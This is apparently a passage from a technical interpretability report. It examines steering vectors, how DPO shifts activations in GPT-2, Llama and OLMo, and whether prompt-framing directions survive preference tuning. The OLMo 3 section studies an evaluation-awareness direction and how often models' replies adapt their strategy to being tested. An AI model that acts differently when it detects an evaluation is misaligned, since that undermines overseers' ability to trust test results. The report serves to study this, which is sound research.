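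StateSwap also replaced whole activations, as did the patching experiment on moral framing, so neither lost anything by averaging over items. To see when averaging matters, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the activations for the two versions of item $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the activation. For small changes, the average effect of a swap is

$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i=\bar g\cdot\bar\delta+\frac1n\sum_i(g_i-\bar g)\cdot(\delta_i-\bar\delta)$$

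The term $\bar g\cdot\bar\delta$ is the average effect of adding the mean difference to every item. If the model responded the same way to a given change on every item, the remaining term would be zero, and steering at the natural strength would have the same average effect as swapping. Averaging therefore loses part of the effect only when the model's response varies across items in a way that correlates with the differences.

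Suppose two questions have differences $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$, and gradients $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A swap raises the score by 3 on each question. The mean difference is $(2,0)$, and adding it changes neither score, although the first entry separates the two versions on both questions. Something like this is quite plausible for multiple-choice questions, because the correct letter changes from one question to the next and an average over questions can't contain it.

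Some of the failed tests may have used the wrong layer. Walsh and Barkett tried only layer 18, and Liu and colleagues built their direction at layer 12, where they measured a separation of 24.7, compared with 81.6 at layer 17. But Maczan's vectors worked at a middle layer, and patching the last token at layer 20 changed the moral verdicts of the tuned Gemma-3-4B. Different framings may well need different layers, and only a sweep over layers would show whether they do.

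The dose matters too. Maczan tried four multiples of the disclaimer vector, pooling the three models. The unsteered rate of disclaimers was 54%.

| Multiple of the vector | Added | Subtracted | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who tried only a multiple of 1 would have found almost no effect, and one who tried only 6 would have found that adding and subtracting the vector both eliminate disclaimers. Without steering, the two versions of the wager prompts differed by 137 along the paper-loss direction. If that figure uses the same unit-length direction as the steering, strengths of 100 and 150 were about right, and steering strength is not an obvious reason for the failure.

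Decoding is still relevant to control. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better on data sets whose positive and negative activations are better separated. It also works better when the activation differences from individual training pairs point in similar directions. Researchers can check both properties before they intervene, but neither guarantees success in a particular case.

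### Hewitt's objection to reading directions as concepts

The argument so far assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample by using gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

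The two results challenge two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The first part is that a larger component along a direction means more of the concept, and the second is that adding directions combines their concepts. Hewitt concludes that interpretability researchers shouldn't rely on either assumption and should expect models to respond to interventions in complicated ways.

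For a small enough step, any smooth output does change in proportion to the strength:

$$f(h+\alpha v)\approx f(h)+\alpha\,g\cdot v$$

Here $f$ is the output and $g$ is its gradient at $h$. Four tasks at four strengths are possible only because steering often uses steps too large for this approximation to hold. The objection therefore weakens any inference from one strength to another. A null result at five strengths doesn't rule out an effect at a sixth, and the lack of a sign reversal in the wager experiment is less decisive than it looks, because a non-linear response need not reverse. The objection also weakens the inference that a vector is how the model represents a behaviour because it produces that behaviour.

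Two other papers give reasons to doubt that last step. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so behaviour can't show which one is the model's own. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which could be a fault of the dictionary as well as of the vectors.

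Hewitt's objection doesn't apply to the probe results, since they don't depend on how the model responds to artificial vectors. It applies less to swapping activations between two real prompts, because the model produced each activation itself, although the combination with the rest of the prompt is still artificial.

It is harder to say how much the objection matters for directions computed as a difference of means. Hewitt's vectors were optimised to produce exactly this behaviour, so they show that such directions exist, but not that ordinary ones behave this way. He anticipates this complaint and replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, no more natural than learned vectors, and that learned vectors steer better. Anyone who thinks mean differences are special therefore has to argue for it, but the reply doesn't show that mean differences change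 meaning with steering strength. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. To test whether a framing direction is, researchers can steer with it at a range of strengths and check whether behaviour unrelated to the framing appears at any of them.

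## What DPO changed in GPT-2, and why a direction can survive it

The idea that preference tuning bypasses a behaviour without deleting what produces it comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). They used DPO to stop GPT-2 medium from producing insults and obscenities, then compared its weights and activations before and after. The paper's first version, from January 2024, covered only GPT-2, and the conference version added Llama-2-7B. Both are base models, and DPO was the only training between the two measurements, so the comparison isolates its effect.

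The study describes how DPO moves activations. It doesn't address framing, but the kind of movement determines whether a framing direction can survive.

### Finding the toxic vectors

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. A neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the MLP adds their combined output to the residual stream:

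$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=a(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming activation and $a$ is a nonlinear function. The key determines which activations trigger the neuron, and the value vector is what the neuron then outputs.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's activations, averaged over tokens. The data set had 561,808 comments, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's weights. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely. Some of these vectors promoted obscenities, one promoted "delusional" and "hypocritical", and another promoted "idiots" and "stupid".

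To check that the vectors influence the output, Lee and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. The mean toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of one toxic value vector from the last layer's activations lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's weight vector lowered it to 0.245.

The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 preference pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred answer was GPT-2's most likely continuation. The rejected answer was what GPT-2 generated when the same probe was used to push its activations towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Because the probe was used both to generate the rejected answers and to identify the toxic vectors, the design favours finding changes along the probe's direction.

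### Small changes that add up

DPO hardly changed GPT-2's weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, and the toxic key and value vectors were practically unchanged. Lee and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty on drift from the reference model. But that penalty applies to the probabilities of answers, not to the weights, so a short training run with small steps could also explain why the weights changed so little.

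After DPO, the toxic neurons fired less strongly on average because the residual stream pointed less towards their keys. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, Lee and colleagues took the difference between the tuned and original models' activations on each prompt. They describe the result as a consistent linear shift out of the region where the toxic neurons fire. They also restored the toxic behaviour, which supports their claim that DPO had not removed the capability.

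How can nearly unchanged weights produce such a shift? Most of the value vectors in earlier layers had moved slightly in the direction opposite to it. GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative value, which flips the sign of these movements, so they add to the shift. To first order, this contribution is

$$\text{shift}(x)\approx\sum_i m_i(x)\,\Delta v_i$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is the change in value vector $i$. There are 77,824 value vectors in the 19 layers before layer 19. If each moved by the same small amount against a common direction, and each neuron had an activation of −0.1, the total shift would be about 7,800 times as large as the movement of any single vector.

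Under the formula, the shift is the same for every prompt when the activations $m_i(x)$ of the contributing neurons don't vary between prompts. That is plausible for neurons that are inactive on nearly all prompts, but Lee and colleagues looked only at prompts that elicit toxic text. One of the two axes in their plot of the shift is the average shift, so the plot would show movement along that axis on average even if the shifts for individual prompts varied a great deal in the other 1,022 dimensions.

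Lee and colleagues found a different mechanism in Llama-2-7B, whose toxicity score fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Each neuron's activation in Llama is the product of two signals, one of which acts as a gate, and both signals fell for the toxic vectors. They did not find the shift in earlier value vectors that produced an offset in GPT-2.

### What later analyses corrected

If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, lowering them directly should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), who include Andrew Lee from the original study, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. They trained each model with DPO on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs, then returned to the untuned model and set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. The table gives mean toxicity scores from a different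 classifier, so the GPT-2 figures don't match those above.

| Model | Untuned | DPO | 256 most toxic neurons set | All helpful neurons set | Probe vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |

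The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of this analysis, put the share at 31.8%. By either estimate, reducing the activation of toxic neurons explains a minor part of DPO's effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of DPO's effect to small shifts across all MLP neurons. They sort these neurons into four groups by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away from it. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO levels reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect.

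Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution along the toxicity probe fell, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. In the remaining neurons the contribution rose, and setting only those to their values after DPO made all four models more toxic than before. Since the four-group test leaves out these harmful changes, it isn't surprising that it sometimes reduces toxicity more than DPO does. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as balancing these opposing effects, but mostly random changes with a slight bias would also produce a nearly even split. Their appendix supports this second explanation, since the size of a neuron's shift was almost uncorrelated with its alignment to the probe (0.001 to 0.004).

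The correction therefore changes the explanation of where the effect comes from, but not the finding that the weights barely move and the toxic vectors remain. Not all later work adopts the correction, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites the original account of offsets that bypass toxic regions.

Neither study settles whether DPO preserves a framing direction. In GPT-2, a set of weights that can produce toxic text survived DPO, whereas a framing direction is a separation between the activations of two groups of prompts. The weights can survive while the separation shrinks, and the reverse is possible.

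### When a shift preserves the framing gap

Suppose tuning adds the same vector $c$ to the activation of every prompt. The mean activations under the two framings become $\mu_1+c$ and $\mu_0+c$, and their difference is

$$(\mu_1+c)-(\mu_0+c)=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

The scatter around each mean is also unchanged, so a newly trained probe does exactly as well as before. The old probe's scores all change by $w\cdot c$, so its AUROC stays the same. Replacing its constant $b$ with $b-w\cdot c$ corrects its cut-off. Wehner and Fritz (2025) suggest in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that something similar happened when they used supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on a probe's toxicity score. They think the scores fell but stayed in the same order, so a lower cut-off would restore much of the accuracy.

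If the average shift depends on the framing, with $c_1$ for one and $c_0$ for the other, the new gap is

$$\mu_1'-\mu_0'=(\mu_1-\mu_0)+(c_1-c_0)$$

Only $c_1-c_0$ can change the gap between the means. By the LEACE criterion, linear erasure requires $c_1-c_0$ to cancel the old gap in every entry.

The two-entry model from the start of the report illustrates this. Its sympathetic mean is $(2,0)$, its condemning mean is $(-2,0)$, and its readout is $(0.5,0.5)$. The last column gives the chance of "Yes" at the sympathetic and condemning means.

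| Shift, sympathetic | Shift, condemning | New gap | Fresh probe, AUROC | Old probe, accuracy | Chance of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (4, 0) | 0.998 | 98% | 73% and 27% |
| (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) | (4, 0) | 0.998 | 75% | 27% and 5% |
| (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) | 0.977 | 58% | 12% and 12% |
| (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 50% | 38% and 38% |

In the second row, tuning makes the model say "Yes" less often to everything. The difference in how often it says "Yes" under the two framings falls from 46 percentage points to 22, although the framing gap is unchanged and still shifts the log-odds by 2. Someone who measured only the answers might conclude that tuning had halved the framing effect.

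In the third row, both shifts point the same way, but the sympathetic one is three times as long. This completely removes the framing's effect on the answer, but a fresh probe still identifies the framing with an AUROC of 0.977. The framing becomes undecodable only in the last row, where the difference between the shifts is exactly opposite to the original gap.

A shift that is constant across prompts at one layer may not stay constant at later layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so the offset can move some prompts across a threshold but not others. In the proposed explanation for GPT-2, the offset works this way, switching off neurons that had fired on some prompts. The derivation therefore guarantees an unchanged gap only at the layer where the shift is constant.

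### What the DPO loss rewards

The DPO loss contains only answer probabilities, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their activations differ. If a framing is decodable but doesn't affect any answer in the training data, removing it doesn't lower the loss. The same is true of anything in the prompt that raises the log-ratios of both answers equally, because the loss depends on differences between rewards and not on their absolute values, as *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

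A less obvious point is that DPO doesn't necessarily reduce a framing's effect even when people prefer the same answer under both framings. For two answers to the same prompt, DPO's exact solution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Subtracting this equation for the condemning version of a prompt from the one for the sympathetic version gives

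$$\text{framing effect after}=\text{framing effect before}+\frac{g_1-g_0}{\beta}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the reward gaps between the two answers under the sympathetic and the condemning framing. If the gaps are equal, the framing changes the log-odds by exactly as much as before.

For example, suppose the reference model's log-odds of "Yes" are +1 under the sympathetic framing and −1 under the condemning one, labellers prefer "Yes" 80% of the time in both cases, and $\beta=0.1$.

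1. Under the usual assumption about preferences, the reward gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ for both framings.
2. Dividing by $\beta$ adds about 13.9 to both log-odds, which become 14.9 and 12.9.
3. The model now answers "Yes" more than 99.999% of the time under either framing, so the answers no longer show any framing effect.
4. The difference in log-odds is still 2.

That difference would fall to zero if the reward gap were smaller by $0.1\times2=0.2$ under the sympathetic framing, which corresponds to labellers preferring "Yes" 76.6% of the time under that framing and 80% under the condemning one. So a small difference in the labels can cancel the effect, or double it if it goes the other way. Real training stops before it reaches the exact solution, and a finite model can't adjust every prompt independently, but the calculation shows that agreement between labellers does not by itself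 push the model to treat the framings alike.

DPO could still erase a framing as a side effect. If the labels favour a smaller framing effect, training can reduce it by cancelling the framing just before the output or by weakening the earlier computation that detects it. Both give the same loss, so the outcome depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. The pressure to erase the framing is greater when the rejected answers echo it throughout, for instance by repeating a prompt's condemning language. Discouraging those answers changes the probabilities of many tokens, so the framing has to lose its influence along many readout directions instead of one.

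Wehner and Fritz report a case in which toxicity became harder to decode after DPO. They trained the base version of Gemma-3-1B on pairs ranked by a text classifier for toxicity, which lowered the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%. On the tuned model, probes trained before DPO had an AUROC of 0.866, and probes trained after it had only 0.770. When they ranked the pairs by a probe's scores instead, all the probes stayed above 0.92.

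The result is weak evidence of erasure. The old probes' AUROC of 0.866 shows that a direction at least that good exists in the tuned model, so training fresh probes must have failed to find it. A likely reason is a lack of toxic examples, since at a toxicity rate of 11% a training set of 500 replies would contain only about 55. If the test set was the same 100 replies used to measure toxicity, it had about 11 toxic replies, which gives the fresh probes' AUROC a standard error of about 0.09. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and call their results noisy. Their probes also read the model's own replies, which DPO trains directly, whereas a framing is in the prompt.

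### Is DPO a single steering vector?

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, December 2025) goes further than the GPT-2 study and claims that DPO in general amounts to adding nearly the same vector to every activation, so the matrix of shifts would have a rank close to one. It concludes that DPO teaches a model to behave as if it had certain values without believing in them. The paper's derivation and measurements support different claims.

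The derivation starts from the last layer's activation $h$ and the output vectors $e_w$ and $e_l$ of a preferred and a rejected token:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h\cdot(e_w-e_l)$$

If training leaves the output vectors fixed, the quickest way to widen this gap is to move $h$ along $e_w-e_l$. But this direction isn't universal, because it differs between preference pairs. One pair may prefer "Yes" to "No" and the next "Paris" to "London". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) make this point in *MetaSteer*, and add that for longer answers the identity is exact only at the token where the two answers first diverge. Moreover, DPO changes activations only indirectly, by changing weights, so the shift on one prompt also depends on what the model learned from all the others.

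Raina and colleagues evaluate the gradient at many points around one activation and observe that the gradients are parallel. This check can't fail, because they hold the token pair fixed, and the formula then makes every gradient parallel to $e_w-e_l$ whatever DPO does to a real model.

On held-out prompts, they subtracted the base model's final-layer activation from the tuned model's and compared each prompt's shift with the average shift, which they call $v^\star$. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine similarities with the average were mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. They also decomposed the set of shifts into orthogonal directions for Llama-2-7B and a model they call Mistral-1.3B, on two sets of preference data. The second-largest singular value, which measures the strength of the second direction, was typically less than a tenth of the largest. They also raised or lowered alignment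 scores by moving activations along the learned direction.

So most of the shift on these prompts does seem to be shared, but it may not be the direction from the derivation. The paper uses $v^\star$ for both the average shift and an average of token differences, and never reports the cosine between them. The training also used $\beta=1$, ten times the value in Yang and colleagues' and in Wehner and Fritz's experiments. A higher $\beta$ ties the model more closely to its reference and may keep the changes small and simple.

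The shifts also vary more than "nearly rank one" suggests. A cosine of 0.94 means that about a third of the shift's length (0.34) is perpendicular to the average. That is 12% of the squared length, and if no other direction has more than a tenth of the leading singular value, this remainder must be spread over more than a dozen directions. The decomposition also uses the raw shifts, without subtracting their mean, so any large common offset will produce one dominant singular value, however complicated the variation around it is.

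Yang and colleagues' last column provides independent evidence of how much of DPO's effect a constant vector can reproduce. Subtracting the probe vector from every token's final-layer activation achieved 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in Gemma, 70% in GPT-2, 63% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. In each model, it harmed the prediction of ordinary text slightly more than DPO did. A better vector might do more, but these figures fall short of showing that a single vector accounts for all of DPO's effect.

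The loss itself also doesn't force the shift to be constant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses a variant of DPO to learn one vector, which it adds to all input tokens at one layer of Llama-3.1. The shift at that layer is constant by construction, so the gap between two framings can't change there. Jafari and colleagues use the standard DPO loss to train small changes to the attention matrices, and the resulting shifts depend on the context. How closely their average shift matched an ordinary steering vector varied by concept.

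For framing, the important detail is in Raina and colleagues' own formula, which lets the size of the shift vary by prompt:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x)\approx h_{\text{base}}(x)+\alpha(x)\,v^\star$$

High cosines are compatible with this because a cosine doesn't depend on length. If $\bar\alpha_1$ and $\bar\alpha_0$ are the average sizes of the shift under the two framings, the new gap is $(\mu_1-\mu_0)+(\bar\alpha_1-\bar\alpha_0)v^\star$. Such tuning can change the gap only along $v^\star$, so the perpendicular part remains. In the third row of the earlier table, for example, the smallest gap that shifts along $(-1,-1)$ can leave is $(2,-2)$.

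In a real model, most of the gap is likely to be perpendicular to $v^\star$. In the tuned Gemma-3-4B, the cosine between the moral framing direction and the Yes/No readout reached 0.31. If $v^\star$ had the same cosine with a framing direction, removing everything along $v^\star$ would still leave $\sqrt{1-0.31^2}\approx95\%$ of the gap's length. An exactly rank-one DPO could therefore stop a framing from affecting the answer, but it could erase the framing from the final layer only if the whole gap lay along $v^\star$.

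The remaining uncertainty is about the part of each shift that is perpendicular to the average shift. If a typical shift has length 10, this part has length 3.4, almost as long as the framing gap of 4 in the two-entry model. It averages out and the gap survives if it is unrelated to framing, but it could remove most of the gap if it differs systematically between framings. Distinguishing these cases requires more than the cosines and singular values. It requires the same requests in both framings, with the average shift computed separately for each.

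## OLMo and talkie: the same model before and after DPO

No published study seems to have used DPO to make a model less sensitive to framing and then fitted new probes to test whether the framing was still decodable. Such a study would need preference pairs that reward the same answer under both framings, and checkpoints from before and after DPO. The benchmark in *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could supply the test material. It contains 24,070 scenarios, with framed versions meant to keep the facts the same. Tuned models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases on average, but the published rates for plain paraphrases average about 18%, so a test of DPO would need that baseline too. The paper's proposed remedy changes the activations while the model runs and doesn't involve DPO.

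The best available evidence comes from models with a public checkpoint for each stage of training, such as the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo models go through pretraining, SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints therefore isolates the effect of DPO, unlike comparing base and tuned Gemma-3-4B.

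The DPO stage is much smaller than the SFT stage. In the OLMo 3 recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows, SFT uses 2.1 million examples and DPO uses 150,000 preference pairs, on subjects such as chat, maths and following precise instructions. If activations change less during DPO, the reason may be the smaller amount of training rather than the method.

### Test or ordinary use in OLMo 3

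Heidari and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. Their evaluation-awareness direction comes from prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator, so it is a framing direction. They recomputed it for the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 3 after pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final stage called Think, which trains the model to reason.

In both sizes, the directions from SFT, DPO and Think had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosine similarity with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, so SFT turned the direction by about 44 and 34 degrees respectively, while DPO turned it by less than 4 degrees in both. The directions' AUROC for separating the honesty benchmark MASK from real conversations also rose after SFT and then roughly levelled off.

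These cosines help with the question that the GPT-2 experiments left open, whether DPO shifts the two framings differently. Any such difference would appear as a change in the gap between them. A cosine of 0.998 limits the part of the new gap that is perpendicular to the old one to

$$\sqrt{1-0.998^2}\approx 0.06$$

of its length. Apart from this small remainder, any difference between the two shifts must lie along the old gap, where it can only lengthen or shorten it. So the direction did not move. The cosine can't show whether the gap shrank, but a gap that had shrunk a lot relative to the scatter should have lowered the AUROC.

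This is the best evidence that ordinary DPO leaves a framing direction in place, but it covers a single contrast. The prompts in each pair differ by only a few words, and Noël found that most of such a direction is specific to the wording. The stable part may therefore be largely the model's representation of those words, which a short round of DPO is unlikely to change. Recomputing the direction from several wordings at each stage would show whether a more general representation is equally stable.

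Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models' replies showed awareness of being tested. Each checkpoint generated three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). The table gives the share of replies that scored above 0, most of which scored 1 (weak or ambiguous signs).

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
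|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| SFT | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| DPO | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Think | 3.23% | 6.10% |

SFT raised the rate in both models. DPO lowered it in the 7B model, from about 112 replies to 75, and raised it in the 32B model, from about 101 to 115. The rise could easily be due to chance. The drop would be unlikely to be chance if the replies were independent, but they may not be, because three come from each prompt.

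Steering gave less consistent results. Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations and measured how much the average awareness score changed. They write in their abstract that the effect grew at every stage, but this is true only of the 7B model. In the 32B model, the effect was largest at the base checkpoint, smaller and about equal at SFT and DPO, and larger again at Think. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation, so these results are about very large changes.

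### Directions for harmful requests and true statements

Maruyama and Pace followed a different set of directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. Their report is an unreviewed forum post with an automated rejection notice from LessWrong, whose rules bar text written with language models. They computed one direction for each of seven kinds of harmful request, such as violence or financial crime, by averaging the layer-15 activations of up to 1,000 examples and subtracting the average for harmless requests.

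The directions fell into three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Instruct checkpoints were very similar to one another, and one of the largest changes came between the base model and SFT. Heidari and colleagues found the same pattern for evaluation prompts.

Maruyama and Pace also tested directions from earlier checkpoints on later ones. Directions from the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps of pretraining worked throughout pretraining but much less well after tuning. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards still separated harmful from harmless requests in the tuned checkpoints.

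Vocabulary accounts for some of this success. The AUROC on ordinary test prompts was already above 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing, so the words alone must have been enough to separate the two groups. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words. On the rewritten prompts, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints but was high again by post-training. The tuned models' scores therefore depend less on shared vocabulary, although the rewritten prompts kept much of the original sentence structure.

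In the control with shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.512 over 20 shuffles, close to chance, but individual shuffles varied much more at late checkpoints than at early ones. A random direction at late checkpoints can line up by accident with some strong distinction in the activations, so one or two shuffles are not enough to establish a baseline for a tuned model.

Harmful and harmless requests differ in what they ask for, so these results aren't about framing. Nor are those for the truth probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, which had lower error on the tuned versions of OLMo 3 (SFT, DPO and final) than on the base models, whatever the number of training labels. With a million labels, the error ($1-\mathrm{AUROC}$) was 0.111 for the 7B base model and 0.072 for the 32B base model. There is no sign here that post-training makes truth harder to detect with a linear probe, but the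 comparison doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from DPO.

### Valence in OLMo-2-32B

A direction can stay the same while its influence on the model's answers changes. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports such a case for valence, which is how good or bad a feeling is. The paper's positive and negative passages describe different events, such as a clear medical scan and an overflowing inbox, so they differ from framings, which are supposed to present the same facts. The result is still relevant here because it separates the stage at which a representation forms from the stage at which it begins to affect choices.

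Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 224 short passages about positive states such as relief and 224 about negative ones such as dread. Berg and Kaiser averaged each passage's activations at layer 32 of 64 and computed

$$v=(I-U^{\mathsf T}U)(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)$$

where $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the averages for positive and negative passages. The rows of $U$ are the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages vary most. Multiplying by $I-U^{\mathsf T}U$ removes those ten directions, so that $v$ doesn't pick up variation that is common in neutral text.

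They computed a separate direction for each checkpoint of OLMo-2-32B.

| Checkpoints compared | Cosine between valence directions |
|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.99574 |
| Base and DPO | 0.99540 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.99984 |
| DPO and final model | 0.99997 |

DPO rotated the valence direction by only about one degree. SFT rotated it by about five degrees, far less than it rotated the evaluation direction in OLMo 3. The models and methods differ, so this doesn't establish that the valence direction is more stable than the evaluation direction. Averaging over every token of hundreds of passages may give a steadier estimate than using the last token of 16 pairs of prompts.

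The test of influence uses steering and works as follows.

1. The conversation contains two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and the model writes a short description of its experience in each zone six times.
2. While the model processes the turns about one of the zones, the researchers add a multiple of $v$, called the dose. At a dose of 1 or −1, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation.
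3. They stop steering and ask the model in which zone it wants to continue.
4. The model then reprocesses exactly the same text without steering, and they ask again.

The last step is needed because steering changes what the model writes, and a gloomy description would put anyone off a zone. Steering also changes the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens for later tokens to use. Berg and Kaiser measure the preference for the steered zone $S$ over the unsteered zone $U$ as

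$$m=\log p_S-\log p_U$$

The value of $m$ after reprocessing gives the effect of the text. Subtracting this from the value of $m$ with the original cache gives the additional effect of the cache, which they call the hidden-state channel.

In a second design, the model writes all its descriptions without steering, and steering is applied only when building the cache. In one session with the final model, full positive steering raised $m$ from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplies the odds of choosing the zone by almost six, although the text was identical. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects in OLMo-2-32B.

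Berg and Kaiser compared the stages by running 80 conversations, written by the final model under steering, through all four checkpoints. They then estimated how steeply $m$ rose with the dose. The hidden-state effect was almost absent in the base model and still small after SFT. It rose sharply after DPO to about its final strength, then fell slightly after RLVR. The results were the same whether they used the final model's direction for all four checkpoints or a separate one for each, as expected from the cosines. They conclude that DPO uses a valence representation that already exists after pretraining.

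This resembles the "unused" state in the two-dimensional model, except that DPO starts the influence instead of stopping it. Base and tuned Gemma show a similar change for a different property, but this comparison isolates a single stage of training.

But the rise may not be specific to valence. DPO can greatly enlarge the differences in log-probability between answers. If it did this for OLMo in general, $m$ would respond more steeply to anything that affects the choice. The effect of the text alone also rose markedly at the DPO stage, as this explanation predicts. Berg and Kaiser built three directions unrelated to valence (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow), which had smaller effects than valence in the final model. Testing these directions on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether their effects grew by the same factor as valence's.

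The final model wrote all the transcripts, which may also favour the later checkpoints, because the transcripts probably resemble what the DPO checkpoint would write more than what the base model would. As with Gemma, the base model may also not have been answering the question. This objection applies less to the small step from SFT to DPO than to the step from base to SFT, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints have both learned to follow instructions.

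One of Berg and Kaiser's variations makes the result slightly more relevant to framing. Steering affected the model's choice about as much when the steered passages described a visit by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visit (a ratio of 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B). Berg and Kaiser infer that the steering attaches a good or bad value mainly to the zone. A sympathetic or condemning account may attach a value to an act in a similar way, but nobody has tested whether DPO strengthens that effect too.

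### The talkie sweep and its correction

A self-published post by bigsnarfdude (2026) covers more framings than the OLMo studies, but its evidence is weaker. It examines talkie-1930-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, at three stages: base, SFT and final, DPO-trained. It uses ten contrasts between framed and neutral prompts, with 50 items per contrast. The framings include emergencies, authority, monitoring, deployment, evaluation and being watched by other people. An emergency prompt, for example, is paired with a neutral prompt of the same length.

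The post doesn't train probes for this sweep. It measures the distance between the two mean activations at each layer and divides it by the activations' typical length there:

$$\text{relative gap}_\ell=\frac{\lVert\mu_{1,\ell}-\mu_{0,\ell}\rVert}{\text{activation length at layer }\ell}$$

This measure leaves out the scatter within each group. If tuning doubles both the gap and the scatter, the relative gap may rise even though a probe does no better than before. The measure also doesn't compare the gap's direction across stages, so it can show where a framing affects the activations most, but it doesn't show whether the direction persisted.

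The gaps for authority, monitoring and deployment peaked at layers 21 to 23 in the base model and at layers 37 and 38 in the final model. The evaluation gap stayed at layer 25 and grew by 0.19. The gap for being watched stayed at layer 15 and rose from 0.139 to 0.508. The author infers that SFT supplied most of the strength of the first three contrasts, and that DPO moved them to later layers and strengthened the other two where they were.

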